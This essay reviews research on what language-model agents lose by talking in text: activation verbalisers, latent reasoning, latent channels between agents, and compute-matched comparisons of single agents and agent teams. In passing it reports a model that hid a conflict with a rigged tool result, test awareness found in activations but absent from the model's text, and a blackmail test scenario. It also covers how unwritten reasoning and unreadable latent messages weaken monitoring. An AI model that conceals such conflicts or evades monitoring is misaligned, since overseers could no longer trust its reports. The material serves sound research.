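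The patterns the lens picks out hold only a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers deleted them, the model still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. But its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero, and its summaries became worse than those of a much smaller model.

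This weakens the argument from raw size. If multi-step reasoning depends on a part of the state that consists of thirty concepts, a list of about thirty tokens could name them. The list would omit how strongly each concept is active, and the model has a new set of concepts at every token and in many layers. The lens also finds only concepts that match a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) describe an improved version that more reliably finds intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out.

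*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 that shows the second fault. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the tool was rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. Two separate methods of inspecting its activations indicated that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that figure. Another agent reading the reply would have had the right number but believed that the tool was working.

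Newer models leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Disclosure rates from 2025 may therefore be too high for current models, though neither company's finding comes from repeating the hint test.

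### Rebuilding an activation from words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest to measuring how much of an activation words can convey. They trained two copies of a model together. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it in under 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser more when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. According to a companion post from Anthropic, the researchers can't check a description directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes, but they can compare the rebuilt activation with the original.

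Their score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ the average of all activations. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Before the main training, the two copies learned from ordinary summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. By the end they reached 0.6 to 0.8.

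The two copies could have reached that score by using a private code rather than ordinary language. To rule this out, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so it depended mostly on the plain meaning of the words.

The unexplained 20 to 40% is too high as an estimate of what language can't express, because the reconstructor may have failed to use information in the description, and because the score was still rising with more training. It also isn't the share of knowledge lost, because squared error gives the most weight to the largest parts of an activation, and the patterns that Anthropic found essential to multi-step reasoning are small. A description could score 0.8 and still omit an intermediate result that the next step needs, or score 0.6 and omit only grammar.

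The high scores are evidence against one version of step 1, in which most of an activation's contents have no equivalent in words. A trained translator with direct access to the activation can express much of it. But the translator uses up to 500 tokens to describe one token's activation at one layer, and ordinary messages contain far less detail about each step.

The descriptions can also be used to test whether activations hold facts that the model's text lacks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was being tested. They took the descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript and marked the transcript if any of them referred to an evaluation. They marked more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's text never mentioned being tested. They also marked 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both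 of which were about designing evaluations. When they rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic, they marked transcripts less often or equally often.

The method also misses things. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions mentioned an evaluation less often than the model's own text did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens rarely fell near the passage where the model had written about it. The descriptions also contain invented details, such as one that named a chronicle never mentioned in the source text about Korean historical records. Such errors occurred at a substantial rate, and further training didn't reduce them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, and confirming anything important by another method. Their team now works mainly on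 safety problems in current models, and Lindsey writes of an urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations.

### Reasoning in continuous states

If choosing a token throws away something useful, a model might reason better by not choosing one. Hao and colleagues built such a model, Coconut, in 2024. It takes the activation that would normally determine the next token and feeds it back in as the next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the step as

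$$h_t = F\big(E(x), e_1, \dots, e_t\big), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t),$$

where $E(x)$ is the prompt in vector form, $F$ is the model, and $g$ either leaves the activation alone or applies a learned adjustment. After a fixed number of these steps, the model writes its answer in words. Training replaces written reasoning with such steps a stage at a time.

An ordinary model keeps some of its computation after it writes a token, because later steps can read the KV cache. But a layer can read only what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens, so a result that first appears in the last layer can influence the lower layers at the next step only through the written token. Coconut removes that restriction. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that a vector can also represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written token commits the model to one. The Coconut paper compares this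 to a search that follows many branches in parallel.

Results from related designs are mixed. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports tests on multiplication and on dynamic programming, where a solution builds on a table of earlier results. The model stored each intermediate number in one vector instead of writing out its digits. It kept most of its accuracy, but it did worse than with written digits on the dynamic-programming problems, where the numbers were larger, even though a vector has plenty of room for them in theory.

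*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) distinguishes Coconut's approach from another family of methods, which give the model more internal computation without long written reasoning. In *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), one such method, the model passes its activations through its layers a second time before writing each token. The paper reports that combining looping with written reasoning improved results by more than the sum of their separate gains. This suggests that written reasoning is more than a degraded copy of internal reasoning, since such a copy should have added little to a looped model. The paper's explanation for the combined gain is that the text breaks a problem into steps while the loop improves the work within each step.

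Neither comparison holds compute equal. The looped model with written reasoning produces extra tokens, and the arithmetic model replaces several digits with one vector. The comparisons therefore don't show whether a model gets more from a vector than from words with the same compute, so they add little support for step 1.

### What another model could use

Step 1 is true insofar as models compute task-relevant things that they don't write down. In the spider and arithmetic examples, the unwritten result determined the answer. How much they leave out is still unknown, because no available measure separates what a task needs from everything else in the model's state.

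Another model would not necessarily benefit from what the text omits, because it may be able to work out the same thing itself. Any capable model that reads the question about the animal that spins webs can arrive at "spider" without help. Similarly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model given the full original text would probably do well on all the tests they used to check whether their descriptions recovered known facts.

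The information may also be in a form that other computations don't use. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. So even inside one model, a fact can be present in a form that only some tasks use, and there is even less reason to expect a model with different weights to be able to read it.

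## Sending internal states instead of text

Step 2 of the argument is that a receiver would do better if it had the information that the sender's text leaves out. The most direct test is to keep the two models separate and change only the link between them. Researchers call a link that passes internal states instead of text a latent channel. In the refund example, the planner would send the solver its activations or its KV cache instead of a written instruction. If the solver then opened the revised price list more often, that would suggest the planner's internal state contained useful information that was missing from the written instruction.

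People who build latent channels generally report better results than with text. But two audits, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) and *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), found that the receivers often weren't using what the senders had sent.

### Embeddings, activations and caches

The smallest departure from text is to skip the step where a model picks a token. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, did this in debates, where several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The aim was to keep the probabilities that are lost when a model picks one token. In one example, LLaMA-2-70B wrote the digit "9" where "6" was correct, and the other debaters could not tell from the text how probable "6" had been.

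An embedding is the vector that a model first assigns to a token. Instead of drawing one token, CIPHER, the method of Pham and colleagues, averages the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, weighting each by its token's probability:

$$\bar{e}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{V} p_t(i)\, e_i.$$

Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $p_t(i)$ is the probability that the model gives token $i$ at step $t$. After "So long and thanks for", the vector would be 0.44 times the embedding of "all", plus 0.33 times the embedding of "the", plus smaller contributions from the other tokens.

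The program feeds this vector back to the sender as its next input. It repeats this step until the nearest embedding belongs to the end-of-text token or the message reaches its maximum length. The other debaters then receive the whole sequence of vectors along with the question. After the last round, the program replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest to produce a readable answer.

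Pham and colleagues chose averaged embeddings because a model trained on embeddings may not be able to process vectors outside their range. CIPHER needs no training, but the models have to share a tokenizer. On five sets of reasoning questions, its debates scored 0.5 to 5.0% higher than debates in text. Some of the gain may come from better reasoning in the sender rather than a richer message, because the sender also receives its own averaged vectors as input while it composes the message, which changes how it reasons.

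In Interlat, developed by Wu and colleagues, the sender transmits activations from its last layer instead of words and learns to compress them into a shorter message. An adapter, a small trained network, converts them for the receiver. They report that Interlat outperformed both single agents and models fine-tuned to reason in writing, and that compression made it up to 24 times faster.

Cache-to-Cache connects two different models that have each read the same prompt into their own KV cache. A trained adapter converts the sender's keys and values to the receiver's format and merges them with the receiver's own. Learned gates determine at which layers this happens. The receiver then answers from the merged cache. The sender generates no text, which saves most of the time a text message would take. *Cache-to-Cache* reports about 3 to 5% higher accuracy than with text, at twice the speed. But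 the adapter translates the cache token by token, so both models need the same context. *Latent Cache Flow* argues that this makes the method unsuitable for agents, whose contexts usually differ.

In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Yang and colleagues also removed text from the sender's own reasoning. Their system, LatentMAS, has several agents that run the same model in roles such as planner, critic and final judge. Each agent except the last takes a fixed number of steps in which its last-layer activation becomes its next input, as in Coconut. Every step adds an entry to the agent's KV cache, which the next agent receives as working memory, and only the last agent writes text. The system needs no training, and Zou and colleagues report higher accuracy than text-based systems on mathematics, science, common-sense and coding tasks, with far fewer generated tokens.

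A copy of the sender can usually rebuild the sender's cache from the text, but not in LatentMAS, where the intermediate steps produce no text. The next agent can get that work only through the cache.

The savings in time are easy to confirm, but the gains in accuracy are harder to interpret. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) tested a way to merge two models' caches without training. The receiver started its answer about 12 times sooner than when the sender wrote it a hint of up to 256 tokens.

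### Whether the receiver uses the message

A rise in accuracy doesn't show that the receiver used the information it was sent. Most latent channels include an adapter trained on questions and answers, which may improve the receiver regardless of the message. Even without an adapter, any message lengthens the receiver's context and changes its calculations.

Wu and colleagues therefore compare three accuracies. $A_M$ is the receiver's accuracy with the message that the sender produced for the current question, $A_D$ is its accuracy with the sender's message for a different question, and $A_R$ is its accuracy with no message. From these they define

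$$G = A_M - A_R, \qquad P = A_M - A_D.$$

The system gain, $G$, is the benefit of the whole arrangement over the receiver alone. The pairing gain, $P$, is the benefit of receiving the right message instead of a mismatched one.

The test of Cache-to-Cache used the developers' released adapter, a sender with 0.5 billion weights and a receiver with 0.6 billion. On MMLU-Redux, a re-checked version of the MMLU exam questions, the receiver scored 30.63% alone, 42.92% with the right messages, and 43.39% with messages about other questions. Results were similar on ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, two sets of multiple-choice science questions.

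| Method | Benchmark | System gain (points) | Pairing gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache | MMLU-Redux | 12.29 | −0.47 |
| Cache-to-Cache | OpenBookQA | 13.40 | 0.00 |
| Cache-to-Cache | ARC-Challenge | 15.44 | 0.42 |
| LatentMAS | ARC-Challenge | 4.86 | 0.60 |

A fifth test, of LatentMAS on mathematics problems, also gave a pairing gain of no more than 0.60 points. These figures have no error margins, but Wu and colleagues trained Cache-to-Cache adapters themselves and calculated confidence intervals for 20 pairing gains. Thirteen of the intervals included zero, and the largest estimate was 2.80 points. Poor training is unlikely to explain the small gains, because when Wu and colleagues repeated the original model pairings, their adapters came within 0.44 points of the published accuracies.

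The adapter itself seems to produce most of the benefit. It takes in the receiver's own cache as well as the sender's, so training can teach it to improve the receiver's cache regardless of what the sender supplies. When Wu and colleagues averaged its output over messages from five other questions, the receiver kept 93 to 96% of its accuracy. With a 0.5B receiver, replacing a 0.6B sender with an 8B one raised the sender's own score on MMLU-Redux by 29.85 points but the system's score by only 3.54.

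Zhang and Emu made the same swap in LatentMAS, which has no trained adapter. They split the system gain into what a message about another problem does to the receiver and what the right content adds:

$$G = (A_D - A_R) + P.$$

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the system gain with a 4B model was −1.00 point, the sum of two larger, opposing effects. A message about another problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and replacing it with the right message raised accuracy by 5.17. With an 8B model, both effects reversed. A message about another problem raised accuracy by 3.96 points, and replacing it with the right one lowered accuracy by 2.29.

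The channel helped more on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The 4B model gained 15.00 points with the right message and 8.33 with a message about another problem, so 6.67 points depended on the right message. The 8B model gained 10.00 points, of which 1.88 depended on the right message. Zhang and Emu tested only 40 to 100 problems in each of these cases, so several of the smaller estimates may be due to chance. The two audits also disagree about LatentMAS with a 4B model on GSM8K, where Zhang and Emu found a pairing gain of 5.17 points and Wu and colleagues found at most 0.60. Their settings only partly overlapped, and neither audit tested more than 200 problems.

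A positive pairing gain doesn't show that the receiver needed another agent. Zhang and Emu also had the receiver produce its own latent message about the problem, using the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, the 4B receiver scored 2.00 points higher with its own message than with the sender's, a difference that could be chance. The right content had helped, but the receiver could have produced it itself. On MATH-500, however, the 8B receiver scored 10.00 points higher with the sender's message than with its own.

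*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* describes a simpler experiment, which removed the transfer between agents. The system then did as well or better in mathematics and science. In writing code, latent collaboration beat a single agent, but agents that exchanged text did much better still. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* suggests a possible reason why the messages contribute so little. In a four-agent system, the transmitted states identified the type of task and the sender's role almost perfectly, but a receiver normally has that information already, and most of the available space held nothing.

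In *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, Wenzel (2026) set out to show that models represent ideas that text can't express. Wenzel used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a short list of active features. Converting a model's state to text and back replaced 88% of the features with different ones. A simple classifier identified the concept a model was processing 99.4% of the time from the features, but only 80.4% from the text.

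By these measures, text loses a great deal. Yet when Wenzel gave agents tasks involving concepts in several languages, the latent channel matched text but never outperformed it, and adding the lost features to a text message didn't help. Wenzel concludes that those features mostly or entirely describe the text's surface form rather than its meaning. The experiments are direct evidence against step 2, but they cover only one group of tasks, and Wenzel suggests that more complex concepts might give a different result.

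### The same draft as text and as internal states

Wu and colleagues also built a channel, Draft-KV, in which the content of the message clearly matters. The sender reads a question and writes a draft of up to 512 tokens, with a brief explanation and an answer. The program then runs the sender over the question and draft again and collects the keys and values of the draft's tokens at four layers. Trained linear maps convert these to the receiver's format. The receiver keeps its own cache and reads the converted entries through an extra attention step, with learned gates that control how much they contribute.

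Training changes only the maps and gates, while both models' weights stay fixed. In the first stage, the receiver reproduces a hidden message from the internal states alone. In the second, it answers general requests using the sender's drafts, and in the third, it answers multiple-choice science questions. The third stage adds a penalty to discourage the interface from making the receiver perform worse when a message belongs to another question.

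With an 8B sender and a 0.5B receiver, accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 37.45% without a message, 78.04% with the right messages and 36.40% with messages about other questions. Matching messages to questions therefore raised accuracy by 41.64 points, while the interface by itself contributed almost nothing.

In Draft-KV, the useful content came from the states the sender produced while writing a draft answer in words. In an experiment with a 1.7B sender, Wu and colleagues retrained the interface to send the states for the question instead of those for the draft. The pairing gain fell from 45.90 to 0.17 points on ARC-Challenge and from 28.23 to 0.09 on MMLU-Redux. This may explain the results for Cache-to-Cache, which sends only the sender's states for a question that the receiver has also read.

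The draft exists as text, so Wu and colleagues could also paste it into the receiver's prompt. This comparison comes closer than the earlier ones to changing only the channel. They tested seven pairs of models on five benchmarks where both models saw the same question. The internal states beat the text in 33 of the 35 combinations, by 5.85 points on average. The advantage depends heavily on the receiver, as shown by averages over the five benchmarks with an 8B sender.

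| | 0.5B receiver | 4B receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 45.2% | 80.5% |
| Receiver with the draft as text | 79.4% | 85.9% |
| Sender's own written answer | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Receiver with the draft's internal states | 87.5% | 88.0% |
| Advantage of states over text | 8.1 points | 2.1 points |

Selection loss can't explain this advantage, because the receiver of the text had the question and the entire draft. A copy of the sender would have lost nothing. But these receivers have different weights, so the loss must occur in expression or interpretation.

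For the 0.5B receiver, most of the loss is interpretation loss. The draft normally ends with the sender's answer, and a program that copied that answer would have scored 85.6%, but the 0.5B model scored 79.4% when given the same draft. In one case, with a 1.7B sender, the question was how many diagonals a regular octagon has. The draft contained the calculation 8 × 5 / 2 = 20 and the matching option, but the receiver chose 8 when given the text. When given the internal states of the same draft, it assigned the correct option a probability of 0.992.

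The stronger 4B receiver recovered much of what the weaker one had missed, scoring 85.9% with the same drafts, slightly more than the sender itself. Part of that comes from its own knowledge, since it scored 80.5% without any message. Wu and colleagues' error analysis also indicates that the small receiver had trouble with the text. With a 1.7B sender on MMLU-Redux, the small receiver corrected 11.0% of the sender's mistakes when it read the draft as text and 13.8% when it got the internal states. The difference was larger on questions that the sender had answered correctly, where the receiver gave wrong answers to 9.0% with text and only 2.8% with states.

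With internal states, the small receiver scored 1.9 points higher than the sender did with its own written answers, and the 4B receiver scored 2.4 points higher. Copying can't account for these margins. Expression loss might, if the states convey a doubt or an alternative that the draft omits. Unfinished drafts are another possible cause. When a draft reaches the 512-token limit before giving an answer, the sender presumably scores nothing, but the receiver can still choose an option from the incomplete reasoning. The 0.5B receiver's margin was 5.0 points on C-EVAL, a set of Chinese exam questions, and 3.0 on MMLU-Redux, and drafts on both averaged more than 350 tokens. Its margin was under one point on each of the three benchmarks where drafts averaged fewer than 300 tokens.

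The internal states also had the benefit of training. Draft-KV's interface went through 25,000 updates, the last of them on questions from the same collection as two of the five benchmarks. The receiver of the text got no training and had to pick an option without reasoning first. The large pairing gain shows that the interface doesn't help by itself, but training may have taught the receiver how much to rely on the sender. A receiver of text could perhaps learn that too, but Wu and colleagues didn't train one for comparison. The interface did learn something that applied beyond the science questions. With the 8B sender and 0.5B receiver, its average advantage over text was 9.0 points on the three benchmarks absent from training and 6.8 on the other two.

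In 14 of the 35 combinations, the sender alone was more accurate than Draft-KV or within one point of it, so a developer could have dropped the receiver and the interface with almost no loss of accuracy. Improving the sender also helped nearly as much with text as with internal states. As the sender grew from 0.6B to 8B, the average system gain rose by 32.6 points with internal states and by 30.2 with text. Draft-KV also takes nearly twice as much arithmetic as sending text, because of its second pass over the draft.

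In separate tests, Wu and colleagues gave each model part of the evidence for questions that combine facts from more than one article. Sending states scored 6.41 points higher than sending text, on average over 14 combinations. Selection loss is possible here because a draft can omit some of what the sender read, and the states of the draft's tokens may retain some of what it omits.

The text results in these tests are a poor basis for comparison. In 9 of the 14 combinations, the receiver did worse with the draft than with no message. The scoring required an exact match, so a correct answer inside a full sentence counted as wrong. In one case, a receiver given a message about a different question wrote that a rapper had sold over 2 million records and got no credit, because the expected answer was "2 million". Draft-KV's training had rewarded answers without explanation, so the receiver of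 text may have lost points for how it phrased its answers.

The average system gain in these tests was also only 2.51 points, although the average pairing gain was 13.49. The pairing gain equals the system gain plus the harm from a wrong message, $A_R - A_D$, which accounted for the other 10.98 points. A large pairing gain shows that the receiver responds to the content of messages, but it doesn't by itself show that the right content helps much.

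### Exchangeable parts and readable messages

A developer who connects components with text can replace one of them with a newer model from another company and keep the rest of the system. Latent channels mostly don't allow this. CIPHER needs a shared tokenizer, and LatentMAS passes caches between copies of one model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Vision Wormhole* that almost all recent work assumes models from a single family. They propose sending messages through the part of a model that handles images, because different families have this input in common.

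A model generally can't use another model's cache unmodified. *Think Before You Speak* replaced the receiver's cache with the sender's, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to about chance in nearly every pair. The exception was a 4B receiver given an 8B model's cache, which scored about 83.5% on ARC-Challenge. With the roles reversed, accuracy was 39.2%.

Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, tested how similar two models have to be for one to use the other's internal states. The sender read a passage containing a fact, and the receiver read the same passage with the fact blanked out. A 1.5B Qwen receiver correctly answered 18% of the questions about the missing facts without help and 66.5% with the full passage. When the sender was a copy of the receiver and the receiver could attend to both models' caches, it answered 55.5% without training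 and 69.5% with a small trained adapter. Activations also worked without training if they replaced the receiver's own at the right layer and at the position of the missing fact. The experimenters had to supply the layer and position, which they could do only because they knew what was missing.

When the sender came from another model family, GPT-Neo, no arrangement did better than a sender that had never seen the fact. The best result with a cache was 8.0%, compared with 8.5% for the uninformed sender. Caches could be incompatible even between closely related models. Deng and colleagues trained an adapter on the receiver's own caches, then used it with caches from three other versions of the same model, all with the same architecture and tokenizer. In a test where one of four caches held the fact, the receiver answered 55.0% of questions with caches from the version trained to follow instructions,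 13.0% with those from the version for code, and 10.0% with those from the version for mathematics.

Attention scores all the keys against one another, so a small shift in the keys can change which tokens the model attends to. When Deng and colleagues replaced the receiving model's keys with the most similar ones it had produced for other texts, accuracy fell to zero.

The failure between families comes from one pair of small models and a conversion fitted on only 40 examples, so it doesn't rule out such transfer. Draft-KV connected a 3B Llama model to the 0.5B Qwen receiver and beat text by an average of 3.4 points on the five shared-question benchmarks. But Wu and colleagues had to train an interface for that pair, as they did for every other pair. Ten different models, each linked to every other in both directions, would need 90 interfaces, and an eleventh model would add 20. Updating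 a model might mean fitting its interfaces again, since Deng and colleagues' adapter failed with two versions of the model it was trained on. New tasks can require retraining too. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that learned channels brought no detectable benefit when reused on tasks of a different kind.

People can also read text, which Liu calls its decisive advantage. An engineer who reads the planner's instruction can see that "the March price" is ambiguous when there are two March lists, but a cache would show her only numbers. CIPHER's vectors are partly readable because a program can look up the token nearest to each one, but the lookup omits the alternatives that CIPHER is designed to preserve. The translators that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained can describe an activation in words, but the descriptions also contain made-up details.

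Unreadable messages are also harder to control. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* warns that internal states may contain sensitive information even when nobody can read them, so a planner's cache could pass a customer's private details to a solver that doesn't need them. Drexler counted the ability to monitor messages as an advantage of separate services, and a latent channel would remove much of that ability.

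According to Liu, the field has settled on using text for final answers and justifications, and latent channels for signals between agents. That would make the refund mistake hard to trace. The customer would still get a readable answer of £480, but nobody could read the planner's message and see that it left out which price list to use.

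## One agent against several at equal compute

Step 4 of the argument is that, at equal compute, nothing gained by dividing the work makes up for what is lost at the boundaries between agents. Testing this requires giving one agent and several agents the same compute budget, which many reports of multi-agent success don't do. Anthropic described a multi-agent system it had built for research in June 2025, and Tran and Kiela note that Anthropic attributed much of the apparent advantage of such systems to extra compute. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's figure of 15 times more tokens but doesn't give the baseline. A single agent might have improved as much with the same number of tokens, so a gain of this kind doesn't show that several agents work better than one.

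### What to hold equal

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, lists six resources that a comparison can match: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and the use of outside tools. Many studies match the number of model calls instead. No experiment can match everything at once, and each choice tends to favour either the single agent or the group.

| Unit held equal | What it leaves uncounted | Design it tends to favour |
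|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | Reading prompts and messages | Several agents, which often read the same text repeatedly |
| All tokens | The lower price of cached input | Several agents with short contexts, if the single agent keeps rereading a long one |
| Calls | The length of each call | Whichever design reads and writes more per call |
| Money | Waiting time | One agent, if working alone is cheap but slow |
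| Time | How many agents work at once | Several agents working in parallel |

Whether one agent or several is more efficient can depend on whether the comparison counts tokens, money or time. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) compared a single agent with a multi-agent system at writing reports on failed software tests. The single agent used more tokens in total, but most of the extra tokens were cached input, which is cheap. It cost about 0.75 Swedish kronor per report and took 40 seconds, while the multi-agent system cost 1.5 to 1.75 kronor and took 130 seconds.

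Calls and tokens can also differ widely. Suppose $K$ agents each answer a question and then revise their answers over further rounds, reading what the others wrote in the round before. After $T$ rounds they have made $KT$ calls. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many separate single-agent answers would use the same number of tokens:

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r,$$

where $r$ is the written answer's share of the tokens in one single-agent call. With five agents, two rounds and $r = 0.5$, the agents make 10 calls but use as many tokens as 20 separate answers. Some theoretical results favour multi-agent systems without matching any unit. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* points out that one proof that their advantage grows with the length of a task gives them several calls at every step and the single agent only one.

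*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) shows how much the value of an agent team depends on the choice between time and money. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, had agents build 50 web applications from written specifications and scored each application by the share of tests it passed. In a team, a lead agent could hand parts of the work to as many as five subagents at once. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol at two levels of reasoning effort.

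| Set-up | Score | Cost per application | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, medium effort | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12.4 min |
| Team, medium effort | 84.9% | $3.07 | 11.9 min |
| Single agent, maximum effort | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38.4 min |
| Team, maximum effort | 90.4% | $8.54 | 27.6 min |

At medium effort, the team scored 7.3 points higher than a single agent in about the same time, a statistically significant difference (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 12.4 points). The team's advantage at equal cost is uncertain because Vals AI didn't test a single agent at around $3. A straight line between the two single-agent results gives an estimate of about 83.5% at that price, only 1.4 points below the team. With a margin of error of about 5 points on the measured gain, the data are too imprecise to confirm a difference that small.

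The other three comparisons between teams and single agents showed no significant difference. At medium effort, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.5% alone and 91.2% as a team, and the team cost more than twice as much. At maximum effort, the team scored 3.4 points higher than the single agent but cost $122 per application instead of $24. Most of the extra cost came from rereading, as the subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

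Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule for comparing a single agent with a team when their budgets differ. If the single agent uses no more resources than the team and scores at least as well, the team has shown no gain from communication. If the team scores higher, that counts as a gain over that single agent only if the single agent used at least as many resources. Any other outcome is inconclusive. By this rule, GPT 6 Sol's 7.3-point difference is inconclusive when resources are measured in money.

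### Six budgets and five multi-agent designs

Tran and Kiela measured compute in thinking tokens. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require several facts in succession. The prompts contained no source documents, so the models had to answer from memory.

The single agent could spend the whole budget on one call. The five multi-agent designs divided it:

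- The sequential chain is the pipeline described earlier, in which workers take the steps of a plan in order.
- In the subtask design, workers solve separate parts of the question in parallel.
- In parallel roles, two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all receive the whole question.
- In debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other's answers.
- In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

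The table gives average accuracy over the eight combinations of model and question set, at three of the six budgets.

| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Sequential chain | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parallel subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Parallel roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
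| Ensemble | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

The single agent had the highest average at every budget of 500 tokens or more. At 10,000 tokens, however, parallel roles, debate and the ensemble were within 0.6 points of it. The two designs that split the question into parts trailed by more, the subtask design by 2.7 points and the sequential chain by 3.9.

The chain's lower score is unlikely to be due to chance. On the 1,175 MuSiQue questions at 1,000 tokens, Qwen3 answered 96 correctly as a single agent but not as a chain, and the reverse was true for 60. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the counts were 124 and 72. If the two designs were equally good, splits this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The single agent also stayed ahead when Tran and Kiela reworded the questions to guard against memorised answers.

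The averages have some exceptions. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate beat the single agent by 5.1 points at 5,000 tokens and by 3.0 at 10,000. When Tran and Kiela removed the cap and compared five versions of Gemini, the chain scored almost as well as the single agent with most of them. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest, scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% as a chain.

### Budgets and actual use

Each budget was an upper limit, and the designs used different amounts of it. With Qwen3 on FRAMES and a limit of 10,000 tokens, the single agent used an average of 1,307 thinking tokens, the chain 1,808, debate 4,061 and the ensemble 5,571. The ensemble used more than four times as many thinking tokens as the single agent and reached the same accuracy, 26.3%.

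By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, this strengthens the evidence against multi-agent gains, since the single agent did as well with less compute. Under the same rule, debate's lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't count as a gain. At the 10,000-token limit on MuSiQue, Google's software reported about 6,600 thinking tokens for debate and 1,500 for the single agent.

Actual token use was most closely matched for Qwen3 on MuSiQue with a 500-token limit, where the single agent and the chain each averaged 495 tokens. The single agent answered 25.0% of questions correctly and the chain 22.6%. Debate used all 500 tokens and answered 22.9% correctly.

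Tran and Kiela couldn't control the amount of thinking in Gemini models. Google's documentation describes the budget setting as a guide, and the reported token counts don't match the visible text. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the reported count for a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent averaged 1,687. The visible thinking came to 251 words, or roughly 359 tokens, only about 5 tokens more than with a budget of 1,000. The chain produced roughly 977 visible tokens with the same 10,000-token budget because it made several calls, each with its own thinking. Tran and Kiela therefore compare Gemini systems by requested budget, the only quantity they could set.

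This explains much of the exception at 100 tokens, where the chain beat the single agent by 7.4 points on average. Its lead averaged 2.1 points on the two open models, which stayed within the limit, and 12.7 points on the two Gemini models, which didn't. In the most extreme case, Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, the chain scored 65.4% and the single agent 36.8%, but the software reported 281 thinking tokens for the chain and 84 for the single agent.

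The chain's small lead over the single agent on the open models may come from reasoning that doesn't count toward the budget. Workers write short outputs for one another after they finish thinking, and those outputs can contain intermediate results. The single agent was told to return only the final answer, so it had nowhere else to reason once its 100 tokens ran out.

### Why the chain trails

Several agents could score lower than one because their messages lost information, each agent had too little budget, the prompts or the plan were poor, or the agents drifted away from the question. Tran and Kiela's data help separate some of these causes.

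The ensemble is weaker mostly because its members split the token budget. Each member sees the whole question directly but gets only a fraction of the tokens. The ensemble trailed the single agent by 8.5 points at 1,000 tokens but by only 0.6 at 10,000, where each share was large enough. The chain trailed by 3.9 points at both budgets, so something other than the size of the shares must be holding it back.

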